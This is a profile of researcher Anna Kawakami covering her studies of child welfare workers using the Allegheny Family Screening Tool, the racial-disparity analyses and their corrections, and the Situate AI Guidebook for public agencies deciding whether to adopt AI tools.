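# Anna Kawakami: Carnegie Mellon researcher on AI in the public sector

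## Who is Anna Kawakami, and what is her role now?

Anna Kawakami is a human-computer interaction researcher who studies how AI affects work in public services, teaching and care. She completed a PhD at Carnegie Mellon University in 2026 and is now a research scientist at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US federal agency for measurement and technical standards. In most of her research, she asks whether an organization should build or use a particular AI tool at all, and who gets a say in the decision.

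She works in teams that usually include her doctoral advisors, Kenneth Holstein and Haiyi Zhu. With other colleagues, the three have studied child welfare workers who use a risk score. They also developed the Situate AI Guidebook, a set of questions and a procedure for deciding whether and on what conditions a public agency should go ahead with a proposed AI tool. Most recently, in *AI Failure Loops in devalued work*, Kawakami (2026) argues that there is a cycle in work that society undervalues, in which low regard for workers' expertise leads to flawed AI, and the flawed AI further lowers the standing of that expertise.

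### Human-computer interaction and AI in public agencies

Human-computer interaction is the study of how people use computers and how to design computer systems that suit them. It draws on psychology, design and the social sciences as well as computer science. A researcher in the field might watch people at work, interview them, show them sketches of software not yet built, or run an experiment. Carnegie Mellon University founded its Human-Computer Interaction Institute in 1993. In a job advertisement titled *Research Associate*, the university describes the institute's subject as the relationship between computer technology, human activity and society.

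Much of Kawakami's research takes place in public sector agencies, the federal, state, county and city bodies that provide services such as child welfare, housing or health. The Roosevelt Institute (2025), a think tank, describes state and local governments using chatbots, software that transcribes audio or summarizes policies, and automated tools that determine who is eligible for benefits. Tight budgets make the promise of higher productivity attractive, but the institute warns that AI can make public employees' work more stressful and devalue their skills.

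Kawakami has concentrated on AI decision support tools, which give a prediction or recommendation to a person who makes the final decision. Her work often returns to the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), a risk score for child maltreatment reports. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, shows the score to the workers who screen these reports. Before a worker sees such a score, other people have chosen the problem, the outcome to predict and the data to use. Kawakami's interest in agencies concerns these earlier choices. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organization, says she studies how agencies decide whether to adopt AI and how to govern it, and works with agencies and community groups on new processes and tools for making those decisions.

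On her homepage, Kawakami groups her AI research into three levels: the individual worker, the organization, and society. She calls this a social ecological approach, since conditions at each level affect the others. How a call screener responds to a risk score, for instance, may depend on her training, what her agency rewards or forbids, and public policy. Kawakami wants decisions about AI to "meaningfully augment worker capabilities and protect worker power as first-order priorities".

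### Wellesley, Oxford and Microsoft

Kawakami attended Wellesley College, a women's liberal arts college in Massachusetts, from 2017 to 2021. She graduated with a bachelor's degree in computer science with honors and a minor in economics. Her advisor was Eni Mustafaraj, for whom she had worked as a research assistant since 2018. Kawakami's CV also lists her as a visiting student in computer science and mathematics at the University of Oxford from September 2019 to June 2020. While there, she assisted Takis Metaxas at the university's Centre for Technology and Global Affairs.

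With Mustafaraj, she studied Top Stories, the panel of news articles that Google displays on many of its search pages. This work led to two papers in 2020, both with Kawakami as first author. One used the panel to examine media coverage of the candidates in that year's US presidential election. The other theorized about how Google's algorithm selects the news. Its title alludes to the Fairness Doctrine, a former rule that required American broadcasters to present contrasting views on public issues. For her honors thesis, she explored how the panel's readers thought it worked.

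She contributed to two other papers that year. One was about the security risks in applets from IFTTT, a service that lets people link apps and devices with "if this, then that" rules. That research came out of a 2019 summer program at Carnegie Mellon under Lujo Bauer and Limin Jia. The other paper was about privacy and activism in the transgender community.

Kawakami began working on AI in organizations through three summer internships at Microsoft Research. In 2020 she worked with Mihaela Vorvoreanu, Ece Kamar and Ben Zorn on an internal report about the company's practices and difficulties in AI reliability and safety. She returned in 2022, working remotely for the Montréal branch of FATE, Microsoft's group on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics in AI, where she studied technology that senses employees' wellbeing at work. She led a study in which people with different roles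 in organizations considered what such sensing might do and whom it would serve. Shreya Chowdhary, an undergraduate intern she mentored, led a companion paper on whether workers can meaningfully consent to it. Both were published in 2023.

That summer Kawakami joined the FATE group in New York, with Alexandra Chouldechova as her mentor. Chouldechova already knew the child welfare field. *Curriculum Vitae* (Zhu, 2026) lists a 2021 paper by Zhu, Chouldechova and colleagues about what people affected by systems for predicting child maltreatment consider fair. Kawakami's internship project instead examined the documents and toolkits that companies and researchers produce to make AI more responsible. Kawakami, Daricia Wilkinson and Chouldechova asked people in law and civil society whether these materials helped them pursue their own goals, and in 2024 reported four barriers those people perceived.

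### Doctoral research and collaborators

Kawakami began her PhD in September 2021. Her two advisors came to the study of AI at work from different backgrounds. One of them, Ken Holstein, has a first degree in psychology and a background in the learning sciences. As a doctoral student he designed Lumilo, a smart-glasses app that alerts teachers when a pupil using tutoring software may need human help. Carnegie Mellon University's *Ken Holstein* profile describes his current research as AI-augmented work, with an interest in the gaps between human and artificial intelligence and in systems that raise the standing of human expertise. In 2026 he left for the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL), which announced his appointment as an assistant professor (EPFL, 2026).

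Early in her career, Zhu studied online communities, especially Wikipedia, and later gig work and online mental health support. She remains an associate professor at Carnegie Mellon, where she directs the Social AI Group. On her website, she says she wears "two hats," designing AI applications and studying, as a social scientist, how people behave around them, including when they decline to use them.

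Hoda Heidari and Amanda Coston joined the two advisors for the research on how agencies choose AI. Heidari is a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon who works on fairness and accountability in machine learning. She led a project, with Zhu as a co-investigator, to build a tool that tests how well fairness algorithms handle specific kinds of bias. Coston, who also did her doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, works on the statistics of algorithms for high-stakes decisions, especially what one can validly conclude from the imperfect data behind them. Kawakami has written three papers with all four.

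| Paper | Subject | First author | Shared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) | Workers' decisions with the AFST | Hao-Fei Cheng and Logan Stapleton, jointly | Holstein, Zhu |
| *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022) | Workers' practices and wishes | Kawakami | Holstein, Zhu |
| *"Why Do I Care What's Similar?"* (2022) | Interface ideas for child welfare tools | Kawakami and Venkatesh Sivaraman, jointly | Holstein, Zhu |
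| *A Validity Perspective* (2023) | Whether a tool predicts what it is supposed to predict | Coston | Holstein, Zhu, Heidari |
| *Training Towards Critical Use* (2023) | Teaching people to weigh AI predictions against their own knowledge | Kawakami | Holstein, Zhu |
| *The Situate AI Guidebook* (2024) | Early decisions about proposed tools | Kawakami | Holstein, Zhu, Heidari, Coston |
| *Studying Up Public Sector AI* (2024) | Power relations behind agencies' choices | Kawakami | Holstein, Zhu, Heidari, Coston |
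| *AI Failure Loops in Devalued Work* (2026) | AI in social work, teaching and home care | Kawakami | Holstein, Zhu |
| *Funding AI for Good* (2026) | Funders' engagement with communities | H. Lin | Holstein |
| *AI Measurement as a Participatory Design Practice* (under review in early 2026) | Who decides what to measure about an AI system | Kawakami | Holstein, Zhu |

Kawakami is first or joint first author of 11 of the 17 papers in her CV, and first authorship in this field normally goes to the person who led the work. The important exceptions in her public sector research are the study of racial disparities and the validity paper, which other doctoral students led and she contributed to.

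In February 2025 the Federation of American Scientists published a policy memo by Kawakami, Zhu and Holstein that proposed a federal center to help state and local governments buy and use AI. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Roosevelt Institute have all consulted her on public sector AI. Her CV lists three policy documents that cite her research, one from the federal Office of Human Services Policy and two from the Center for Democracy and Technology.

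### Fellowships, awards and grants

Three fellowships supported Kawakami's doctorate. Northwestern University's Center for Advancing Safety of Machine Intelligence (CASMI) made her a PhD fellow in 2022. The center and the safety science organization UL also gave Holstein $275,000 for related research on AI-assisted decisions in social settings, with Zhu as co-investigator. The K&L Gates Presidential Fellowship, worth $60,000, goes to three or four Carnegie Mellon doctoral students a year for work on ethics and computing. Kawakami announced it on her homepage in November 2022 but dates it to 2023 in her CV. In March 2023 she won a Graduate Research Fellowship from the National Science Foundation, worth $147,000.

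Her homepage refers to two Best Paper Awards, but her CV and Zhu's each list one, plus an honorable mention. The validity paper won the award at SaTML 2023, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, and Kawakami says this placed it in the top 1% of submissions. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* received the honorable mention at CHI 2022, the main conference in human-computer interaction, which gives honorable mentions to about 5% of submissions.

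In 2024 Google gave $75,000 for a project on AI measurement that Kawakami had proposed with Holstein and Zhu. The three wanted to involve people affected by an AI system early in deciding what to measure, and how, in order to judge the system. The following June, Kawakami and a larger group that included several Microsoft researchers taught a tutorial on the idea in Athens at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing.

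### From the doctorate to NIST

Kawakami proposed her dissertation, "Designing Positive AI Futures for Socially Complex Work With and For Workers", in September 2025. Socially complex work is her term for work that depends on care, emotion and judgment about people, such as social work, teaching and home health care. The title covers both the child welfare studies, which look at individual workers, and the later research on agencies and whole occupations.

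In early 2026, Kawakami expected to receive her PhD that May. Both advisors now list her as a graduate. By June 2026, Zhu's CV listed her among former students as "now at NIST", and in *Contact*, Zhu gives her job title as research scientist. EPFL's *Ken Holstein* page is the most specific, listing her as a 2026 PhD graduate whose next position is AI Research Scientist at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Neither advisor mentions a start date or a team.

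CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute under the Biden administration. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced its new name on June 3, 2025. According to *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable Tech Innovators* in Tech Policy Press, the change brought a stronger emphasis on national security and American competitiveness. NIST calls the center CAISSI in recent notices. The center's work includes testing advanced models, and according to NIST it has assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026.

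The center is a different setting from a county child welfare office, and its aims differ in one respect from the concerns of her doctorate. The focus areas that NIST (2026) listed in March begin with supporting the spread and adoption of AI throughout the US economy, whereas the Situate AI Guidebook leaves open the possibility that an agency should drop a proposed tool. The center's work and her doctoral research also have common ground. Stevie Bergman, who heads applied systems at CAISI, said in May 2026 that people adopting AI need to be able to work out which system is best for their purposes. GovCIO Media & Research's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up* reports the remark alongside a CAISI project on barriers to adopting AI agents in health care, finance and education.

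## What did she and her colleagues learn from child welfare workers who use AI?

Kawakami began her research on public agencies at Allegheny County's child maltreatment hotline, which her team visited in July 2021, shortly before she started her doctorate. Staff there had been using the AFST for almost five years, and other agencies were looking to it as a model. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites a 2021 American Civil Liberties Union survey that found 26 states had considered predictive analytics for child welfare.

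### From a report to a decision

A case starts when someone, such as a teacher or relative, reports a concern about a child. Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate every report of abuse, as defined by the state. Most reports allege neglect instead, and the county chooses whether to investigate these. It investigated 44% of them between 2010 and 2019, according to *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026).

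A call screener questions the caller, looks up the family's history in county databases and then runs the AFST. The tool pulls records on everyone in the report, including parents, other children in the household and alleged perpetrators. The records cover earlier child welfare reports, courts, jail, other county services and the child's birth. Race is not an input. For each child, the tool estimates the chance that a court will remove the child from home within two years if the county investigates. It turns this estimate into a score from 1 to 20, and the screener sees only the highest score among the children.

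Very high and very low scores come with a default. If a score is 18 or more and at least one child is 16 or younger, a "High Risk Protocol" notice replaces the number, and the county investigates unless a supervisor approves an exception. If the score is 10 or less and no child is under 12, a notice recommends against investigating, but staff can still investigate without special approval. In every case, the screener makes a recommendation and a supervisor decides whether to investigate. The investigator who visits the family does not see the score.

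The score therefore predicts what the child welfare system will do over two years, while the worker has to judge, often that same day, whether a child is in danger. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) describe a caseworker who looked for signs such as an empty fridge, beds without sheets or a parent on drugs. They note that a child with no food would starve in less than two years. Workers also told them that some children enter foster care after conflict with a parent, without any abuse, and that many families with real safety problems do not need to have a child removed. The tool's designers chose the two-year period to balance the workers' focus on immediate danger.

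### How workers used the score

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, studied nine call screeners and four supervisors at the county's office. Over two visits, the researchers sat with 11 of them, as an apprentice would, and asked them to think aloud. They watched screeners take 32 calls, seven of which led to a recommendation with the AFST, and watched two supervisors make 14 decisions. They also interviewed all 13, for about 47 minutes on average.

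Workers discounted the score when they knew something missing from the county's records. In one case a high score seemed to come mainly from the father's history, but the screener knew he was in jail and had no contact with the child, so staff overrode it. In another the score was low, but workers sent the report for investigation because a relative who worried them was visiting. They also considered who was calling and why. Repeated reports raise the score, and parents in a custody dispute sometimes report each other again and again.

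Few of the workers knew how the tool worked, and one call screener compared using it to "religious faith". The county publishes documentation online but told its staff little about the model because it feared they would adjust the inputs to get the score they wanted. Workers experimented instead, betting on the score before running the tool or running it with and without a particular relative. They correctly inferred, for example, that earlier reports raise the score. They also believed that listing more people on a report raises it, which is true of parents and alleged perpetrators but not of children, who lower it. One supervisor saw a score drop from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the inputs.

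Some workers admitted agreeing with scores they distrusted, against their own judgment. An internal analytics team held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode the high-risk default, and workers felt that in some months they had exceeded an unannounced limit. They also had to explain each override in writing, and those who used the explanation to point out problems with the tool felt that the replies just told them why the score was right. One screener said that the AFST had never changed a recommendation of theirs, but the researchers had watched the same person switch to recommending an investigation after seeing a high score, even though it was below the mandatory level. This is a reason to be careful with surveys that ask workers how much a score influences them, though one case cannot show how common such discrepancies are.

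Opinions of the score were mixed. All four supervisors and four of the screeners used it when they were unsure or, in one case, in a hurry. One screener found it useful for reports about dirty homes, where it is easy to mistake a moral judgment for a risk to the child. Scores in the middle of the range helped least, because the number came with no explanation.

### What workers wanted instead

Workers wanted to know which facts had influenced a score and by how much. They also wanted help justifying decisions to the caseworkers who would have to investigate, and a real say in improving the model. In response, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues discussed ten possible changes to the AFST's interface, seven of them illustrated with sketches, with 12 workers from the same office (*Why Do I Care What's Similar?*, 2022).

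All eight workers who considered a design for adding or removing factors in the calculation expected it to help. For instance, they wanted to leave out dead relatives and others with no role in the child's life, whom the county's rules required them to include. Six of eight liked a display of the factors that the model had and had not used, but they wanted more detail. If the display said "This is the mother's fourth referral," a screener would also need to know whether all four were about the same incident.

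Showing similar past cases and showing the model's statistical uncertainty are common ideas in AI research, but both led workers to question the assumptions behind prediction itself. Screeners in *Sibyl* (2021), an earlier study of ways to explain such scores, had also objected to being shown similar cases. They said that good practice discourages deciding one family's case by another's, because it can lead to bias or self-fulfilling prophecies. The most popular design would let workers delete irrelevant relatives, but they could also delete relevant ones to get a score they preferred, as the county had feared. The team collected reactions to sketches, so it could not test how often that would happen.

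*Training Towards Critical Use* (2023) tested practice instead of a new interface. Kawakami and her co-authors define "critical use" as the ability to weigh a prediction against knowledge that the model lacks. Researchers usually judge reliance on AI by whether people follow it when it is right and ignore it when it is wrong, but in child welfare the right answer is often in dispute. In a randomized online experiment, people new to screening practiced on cases with an AI score and a written account of the allegations. With practice, their disagreements with the AI came to resemble those of experienced workers, and they explained their choices with details from the written accounts, which the model could not use. The experiment could not show whether such training would make children safer.

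### Did workers make decisions fairer?

If novices are to learn from experienced workers, it matters whether those workers help when they disagree with the score. Cheng and colleagues, with Kawakami as third author, studied this by combining interviews from the same visits with county records. Some earlier studies gave reason for pessimism because they found that judges departed from risk scores in ways that widened racial gaps.

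The team compared the decisions of workers who could see the score with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child who scored 15 or more, and nobody else. The comparison covered reports from August 2016 to May 2018, excluding those in which staff had no choice. For each approach, the researchers calculated the percentages of Black and white children whose cases went to investigation, and the gap between the two.

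Their paper put the gap at 20 percentage points for the score alone and 9 points for the workers. Ten days before the conference, county staff told the team that the county's analyses used a different dataset and different exclusions, and that one of the identifiers in the team's data contained errors. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) reran all the analyses with new data from the county in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*.

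| Decisions (corrected data) | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone, hypothetical, 2016–18 | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Workers with the AFST, 2016–18 | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Workers before the AFST, 2015–16 | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |

The main result held up. Workers' decisions produced a gap 10.8 points smaller than the score alone would have. But in the corrected data, the gap was only 0.7 points smaller than before the county introduced the tool. In the original data, it had seemed to fall from 11.3 points to 9.

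In the original figures, workers narrowed the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children compared with following the score alone. They declined to investigate 22.3% of all Black children and 17.6% of all white children despite a high score. They also chose to investigate 13.1% of Black children and, going by the paper's totals, about 19.5% of white children despite a lower score. Together, these decisions lowered the rate for Black children by about 9 percentage points and raised it for white children by about 2.

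Workers mostly did not set out to reduce racial disparities. One supervisor called the smaller gap "not the intention, just the outcome". Many thought the score gave too much weight to contact with public services, which earlier research suggests is more common among Black families. For example, a parent who uses public mental health care leaves county records that a parent with private insurance may not. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), the team's plain-language account, quotes a worker who thought a prison term from ten years ago had no bearing on the present. Five caseworkers also tried to account for racial bias among the people who make reports.

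The workers' gap was smaller than the score's at every cutoff from 10 to 20, but the choice of 15 matters somewhat, because only one other cutoff would have given the score a larger gap. A technical fault also made the AFST show some wrong scores until December 2017. The researchers used the corrected scores, so some of the apparent disagreement was with scores the workers had never seen. A smaller gap is also not necessarily fairer. If the Black children in these reports were in more danger on average, equal rates would leave some of them without help, and the study did not separate warranted from unwarranted differences.

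### The county and the designers respond

The county's most concrete response was the corrected data. Officials also told the Associated Press in April 2022 that the research was "hypothetical" and that workers can always override the tool. The county had earlier argued that not using the AFST might be unethical, given its accuracy. The corrected data weakened both sides' claims about accuracy. In the original analysis, the score alone matched later outcomes for 51.0% of children, and workers' decisions matched them for 46.5%. With the corrected data, the figures were 48.4% and 50.4%, and Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could no longer say which was more accurate.

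Two of the tool's designers, Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan, responded in their 2026 paper with Katherine Rittenhouse that the comparison with the score alone is "purely theoretical", because the county never meant the AFST to work without people. Cheng and colleagues had acknowledged this, and chose the comparison because critics feared that a future budget cut might lead to automation. Still, the objection limits what can be proved from the 17.9-point gap, which describes a policy the county has not adopted.

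Rittenhouse and colleagues ask instead whether the tool changed what workers did. Using 79,725 neglect reports from 2010 to 2019, they compare the racial gap before and after the AFST was introduced. The gap in investigations narrowed by 3.3 points, from about 11. The gap in removals from home within three months narrowed by about 1.7 points, or nearly half.

Both findings can be true, because a score can be more racially uneven than the workers and still improve their decisions if it corrects mistakes they would otherwise make. The two teams differ more over the cause of the improvement. Cheng and colleagues credit workers' discretion, but Rittenhouse and colleagues find that the gap narrowed most among the highest-scoring reports, where the default leaves workers the least discretion. Their longer series is the better test of the tool's effect, though the tool's designers have a stake in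 the answer. It also relies on the assumption that no other change around 2016 affected investigations of Black and white families differently.

*Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in another setting, provides some support. Researchers randomly varied workers' access to a child welfare risk score and found that access reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children. However, only 4% of the children in that system were Black, and the score came without a default decision.

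The designers also disagree with Kawakami's team about how well the AFST suits its users. Vaithianathan works at Auckland University of Technology, whose research center CSDA produced a summary, *Using a Machine Learning Tool to Support High-Stakes Decisions in Child Protection*, that presents the AFST as an example of human-centered design. That description is hard to reconcile with what the hotline staff said about unexplained scores and feedback that had no effect.

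### Predicting the wrong thing well

Disputes about accuracy assume that the tool is predicting the right thing. *A Validity Perspective* (2023), the paper Coston led, argues that agencies should examine this assumption first. Validity is how well a tool measures or predicts what people say it does. Social scientists have long examined the validity of exams and questionnaires. A math test full of long word problems, for example, may partly measure reading. Coston and her co-authors apply the idea to predictive algorithms and offer questions about whether the prediction task is legitimate and whether the data suit it.

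The first version of the AFST, for example, combined two models, one of which predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years. When parents are feuding, a model that predicts a fourth call after three will often be right, even if the child was never in danger. The designers recognized problems with this target and dropped it in 2018, leaving only the model that predicted whether the child would be removed from home.

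Removal also has weaknesses as the outcome to predict. One screener pointed out that only the agency can remove a child, so its own involvement raises the risk that the tool is predicting. The records also cannot show what would have happened if the county had made the opposite decision. The best evidence for the tool is a finding by Vaithianathan and colleagues, cited by Cheng and colleagues, that children with higher scores on the second version also had more hospital stays for injuries. Unlike foster care, a hospital stay is not the agency's decision, so the link suggests that the score tracks danger across large numbers of children. The score is much less useful for judging whether a particular child is in immediate danger.

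### Press coverage, Oregon and the AFST today

At the end of April 2022, the Associated Press reported the team's findings in "An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns". In the corrected data, 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children had scores in the mandatory range during the tool's first two years.

A few weeks later, Oregon's Department of Human Services told staff that at the end of June its hotline would stop using its own screening algorithm, which was inspired by the AFST. The department said the change would help reduce disparities in which families it investigates. It moved to Structured Decision Making, a system in which workers fill out a standard checklist.

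Oregon acted after the story appeared and gave disparities as a reason, but the record does not show that the article or the research led to the decision. The Carnegie Mellon data were about a different tool in another state, and Oregon did not detail the disparities it had in mind. The policy documents that cite Kawakami's research show that policy staff have read it, but not that an agency changed a tool because of it.

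In January 2023 the Associated Press reported that the US Justice Department was scrutinizing the AFST over concerns about discrimination against families with disabilities. Allegheny County still uses the tool, according to a paper by Rittenhouse and colleagues that a journal accepted in May 2026. The latest version the paper mentions dates from July 2019.

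## How should a public agency decide whether to build or buy an AI tool?

After her research with hotline workers, Kawakami turned to the managers and developers who decide whether an agency will use an AI tool. The anthropologist Laura Nader called this kind of research "studying up" in 1972, when she urged her field to study people with power over institutions as well as people with little.

### How agencies decide now

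For *Studying Up Public Sector AI* (2024), Kawakami, Coston and colleagues approached 19 state, city and county agencies that had used, dropped or considered AI tools, and interviewed 16 people at three US agencies that provide social services. They spoke with six agency leaders, six people who build or analyze AI tools, two frontline managers and two frontline workers. Kawakami conducted all the interviews, and also asked what a future agency should consider before adopting a tool.

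Opinions differed sharply within agencies, even among leaders. At one agency, developers built a risk score for child maltreatment reports, but it went unused because a director opposed it. The director, who belonged to a minority and had been a teenage parent, doubted that the score would have helped when child services looked into her own family. The development team's manager told Kawakami that the tool would have rated the director as extremely low risk. Most of the decision-makers wanted their agencies to use more AI. One researcher who disagreed said that colleagues were tired of hearing the objection that their tools served the agency's goals rather than those of the people it serves.

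Leaders and developers tended to attribute frontline workers' doubts to fear for their jobs or a poor understanding of the technology. One frontline worker who had tested a new tool objected instead that it depended on consistent data, which frontline staff would have to enter, and that people who said it was just a matter of pushing a button did not understand the job. Some colleagues also put little effort into testing the tool. The worker thought they might be afraid of insulting the developers, short of time, or unsure what feedback the developers wanted. A lack of complaints during a trial is therefore weak evidence that an agency's staff approve of a tool.

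An agency that buys a tool may not be able to find out how it works. One city used a product that rated the condition of roads, and a council member noticed that the scores favored repairs in wealthy neighborhoods. The vendor refused to explain the scores because the method was proprietary. Staff said it was hard to know what to demand in a contract before the tool existed, and that a vendor who disliked strict terms could sell to someone else. Vendors also added AI features to the city's existing software without telling anyone, so the city never got to decide whether to adopt them.

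Staff also worried about how scores would be used in court. One tool was for decisions about whether children in care could go home, and a frontline worker feared that attorneys would cite a favorable score against staff who knew the family was not ready. Some agencies' attorneys had advised against building new tools because the output could become evidence in a lawsuit. Several people wanted legal advice earlier in a project, but one leader avoided attorneys because they "only consider the risks and not the benefits."

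Agencies mostly had weak contact with the people who would be subject to a tool. One agency had an outside research committee that included parent advocates and people who had been in foster care. Another wanted this kind of advice but did not know whom to ask, how to pay them, or how to hold meetings outside working hours. A staff member there said that really sharing power over a predictive model "still feels a little foreign."

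Kawakami and colleagues studied only three agencies, which they suspect were more advanced than most. They also acknowledge that participants may not have been candid about their own decisions. The evidence on vendors is especially limited because every quotation about them comes from one leader in one city.

### The Situate AI Guidebook

The same research led to a procedure for making these decisions. Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024) describe in *The Situate AI Guidebook* how they developed it between November 2022 and June 2023 through co-design, in which intended users help with the design. They worked with 32 people from four agencies and three community advocacy groups: seven agency leaders, seven developers and analysts, seven frontline decision-makers and 11 community advocates. The agencies could not supply enough frontline staff, so the team also recruited from outside, including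 social work students with field experience. The two papers share some interviews, so they are not independent evidence.

Each participant chose a situation, such as deciding whether to develop a particular tool or adopt one that another organization already used, and listed the questions an agency should discuss. The researchers waited until then to show the questions from earlier sessions and invite objections. Between sessions they merged duplicates and sorted the list, which grew to 132 questions on four topics.

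| Topic | Questions | An example, paraphrased | Who should attend, at a minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals and intended use | 52 | If the tool did its job perfectly, what problems might it cause elsewhere? | Agency leaders, AI practitioners, frontline workers, community members |
| Societal and legal considerations | 38 | Can the people affected take legal action? | AI practitioners, frontline workers, community members, legal experts |
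| Data and modeling constraints | 18 | Has the meaning of the data changed over time? | AI practitioners |
| Organizational governance | 24 | How far does the team that will monitor the tool fall short of an ideal one? | Agency leaders, AI practitioners, frontline workers |

These figures are for version 1.0, as printed in the 2024 paper. The online working version gives different counts for its sections. The printed list still has some repetition; for example, a question about whether the tool serves the agency's priorities or the community's appears three times. It is also odd that the data questions require only AI practitioners, since child welfare workers had objected to the AFST's inclusion of dead relatives.

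An agency starts by appointing a facilitator, and the procedure then has four stages:

1. **Topics and attendees.** The facilitator chooses which topics to discuss and invites people accordingly.
2. **Discussion.** The group meets for a workshop. The authors recommend one or two questions from each major subsection, which reduces the 52 on goals to 19, and attendees can add or substitute others. The facilitator notes disagreements and questions that need more information.
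3. **Report.** The facilitator writes up a recommendation, the reasons for it, any follow-up tasks, and the main arguments against it with the group's responses. The group can meet again as it completes the tasks.
4. **Publication.** The agency publishes the report, holds public meetings, takes anonymous comments online, and then publishes what it learned and what it will do.

An early version required everyone to agree on the recommendation. Participants considered this impractical because colleagues have different values and goals, and the researchers dropped the requirement. They now count it as a success if an agency understands its disagreements well enough to change the tool or the problem it addresses. Some participants wanted something less formal. They imagined staff at agencies that had not yet begun developing AI tools using a few of the questions in everyday conversations.

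### A fraud tool, stage by stage

One developer in the study recalled leaders who wanted an AI tool but had trouble saying what it was for. They eventually asked for a model to find fraud in cases where nobody suspected any. The developers tried to talk them out of it because they expected many false alarms and more referrals than anyone could investigate, and an investigation is a serious intrusion into a person's life.

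In the following example, a benefits agency receives the same proposal. The questions come from the guidebook, but the agency, its figures and its staff's opinions are invented.

In stage 1, the facilitator chooses to discuss goals and law, and leaves data and governance for later, if the agency is still considering the idea. She invites the program director, two analysts, two benefits caseworkers, a fraud investigator, an agency lawyer and a welfare rights advocate.

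In stage 2, the group first discusses how rare the fraud is and how reliably a model could predict it. The agency handles 10,000 cases a year, and the analysts estimate that 1% involve undetected fraud. A model that caught 80% of the fraudulent cases and wrongly flagged only 5% of the honest ones would flag 80 fraudulent cases and 495 honest ones, so about six out of seven flagged cases would be honest.

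Next, the facilitator asks what would go wrong if the tool worked perfectly. It would find all 100 fraudulent cases, but the investigator's office can take on only 60 more a year. The director proposes sending only the 60 highest-scoring cases. The analysts reply that this would solve the workload problem but miss at least 40 fraudulent cases, and that they can't tell how many of the 60 would be innocent.

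The group then discusses whether people could legally challenge the tool. The lawyer says they can appeal if the agency cuts their benefits, but not if it only investigates them. A caseworker adds that an investigation can delay payments, and that many records that look like fraud come from mistakes on a confusing form. The director still thinks the agency has a duty to look for fraud.

In stage 3, the report recommends against building the tool because of the false alarms, the workload and the harm to innocent people. As a follow-up, the analysts will check a random sample of past cases to see how common fraud is and how much apparent fraud is really error. The report also records the director's argument that undetected fraud takes money from other claimants. The group agrees to reconsider a smaller version if the sample shows that fraud is more common than the analysts thought.

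In stage 4, the agency publishes the report and invites comments. Several claimants write about the form, and the agency announces that it will revise the form.

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency could have benefited from this kind of arithmetic. Kawakami and colleagues recount that the agency used a fraud detection system called MiDAS for more than two years before realizing that the system had falsely flagged over 90% of its cases.

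The developers in the original case could see the problem without the 132 questions, but they needed their leaders to listen. A workshop would have given them a chance to argue their position, and a written report would have made it harder for leaders to ignore. The procedure does not oblige leaders to follow the recommendation, though, so a director could still order the tool.

### Does the procedure work?

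Nobody seems to have published results from an agency that used the guidebook. The 2024 paper reports that the partner agencies planned pilots, and that the researchers wanted to compare workshops with different mixes of staff and interview people afterward. In December 2025, the team's web page for the *Situate AI Guidebook* (2024) still described it as a work in progress and listed no pilot. Mushkani's *Voices in the Loop* (2026) catalogs 131 existing projects that gave affected people or frontline staff some influence over an AI system, and contrasts them with the guidebook, which it calls "prospective."

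The agencies that helped design the guidebook were also volunteers. Of the 19 that the team contacted, five replied and four joined. These four were willing to spend staff time discussing whether their AI projects were a good idea, and a less willing agency might ignore the guidebook or rush through it. The team tried to avoid yes-or-no questions so that the discussion would not become a compliance exercise, but the list includes "Can we mitigate biases in the model?", which a hurried agency could answer with a simple yes or no.

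A deeper objection is that careful records can weaken participation. In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (2026) studied 22 documents about a police surveillance program in Detroit, Oakland's law on police surveillance technology, and the AFST. They describe a "legibility trap," in which agencies record what fits their categories, such as attendance figures and suggested improvements, and filter out more basic opposition, including demands not to use a system at all. The agency can then truthfully say it consulted people, although little has changed. Pandey and Saxena think legal requirements to consult will not solve this, because agencies would still have to document that they had complied.

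Their criticism is of public agencies' practices in general, but it applies to the guidebook's last stage, in which an agency reduces public comments to themes and tasks. It applies less to the earlier stages, because "Do not build it" is a possible recommendation from the start and the report has a place for arguments against whatever the group recommends. Only a pilot could show whether an agency would write down a fundamental objection in the objector's own terms.

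Frontline workers might not voice such objections. One told the researchers that many social workers are "very non-confrontational" on their own behalf, and suggested that workers first meet separately and write down their concerns. The same worker wanted mandatory attendance, since busy people would otherwise skip the workshops and those who came might not be typical. Others preferred to send one representative. The researchers left the choice open. *Studying Up* recommends training managers to work with frontline staff and respond to their concerns, whereas most existing guidance is about training staff to use the tool.

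Residents have an even less certain place in the process. The paper lists community members among the minimum attendees for two of the four topics, but its authors say the current version is for conversations among agency employees and does not directly support discussions with outsiders. The advocates they consulted wanted to attend, and asked for payment, several ways to take part, and updates on what happened afterward, which agencies had often failed to provide.

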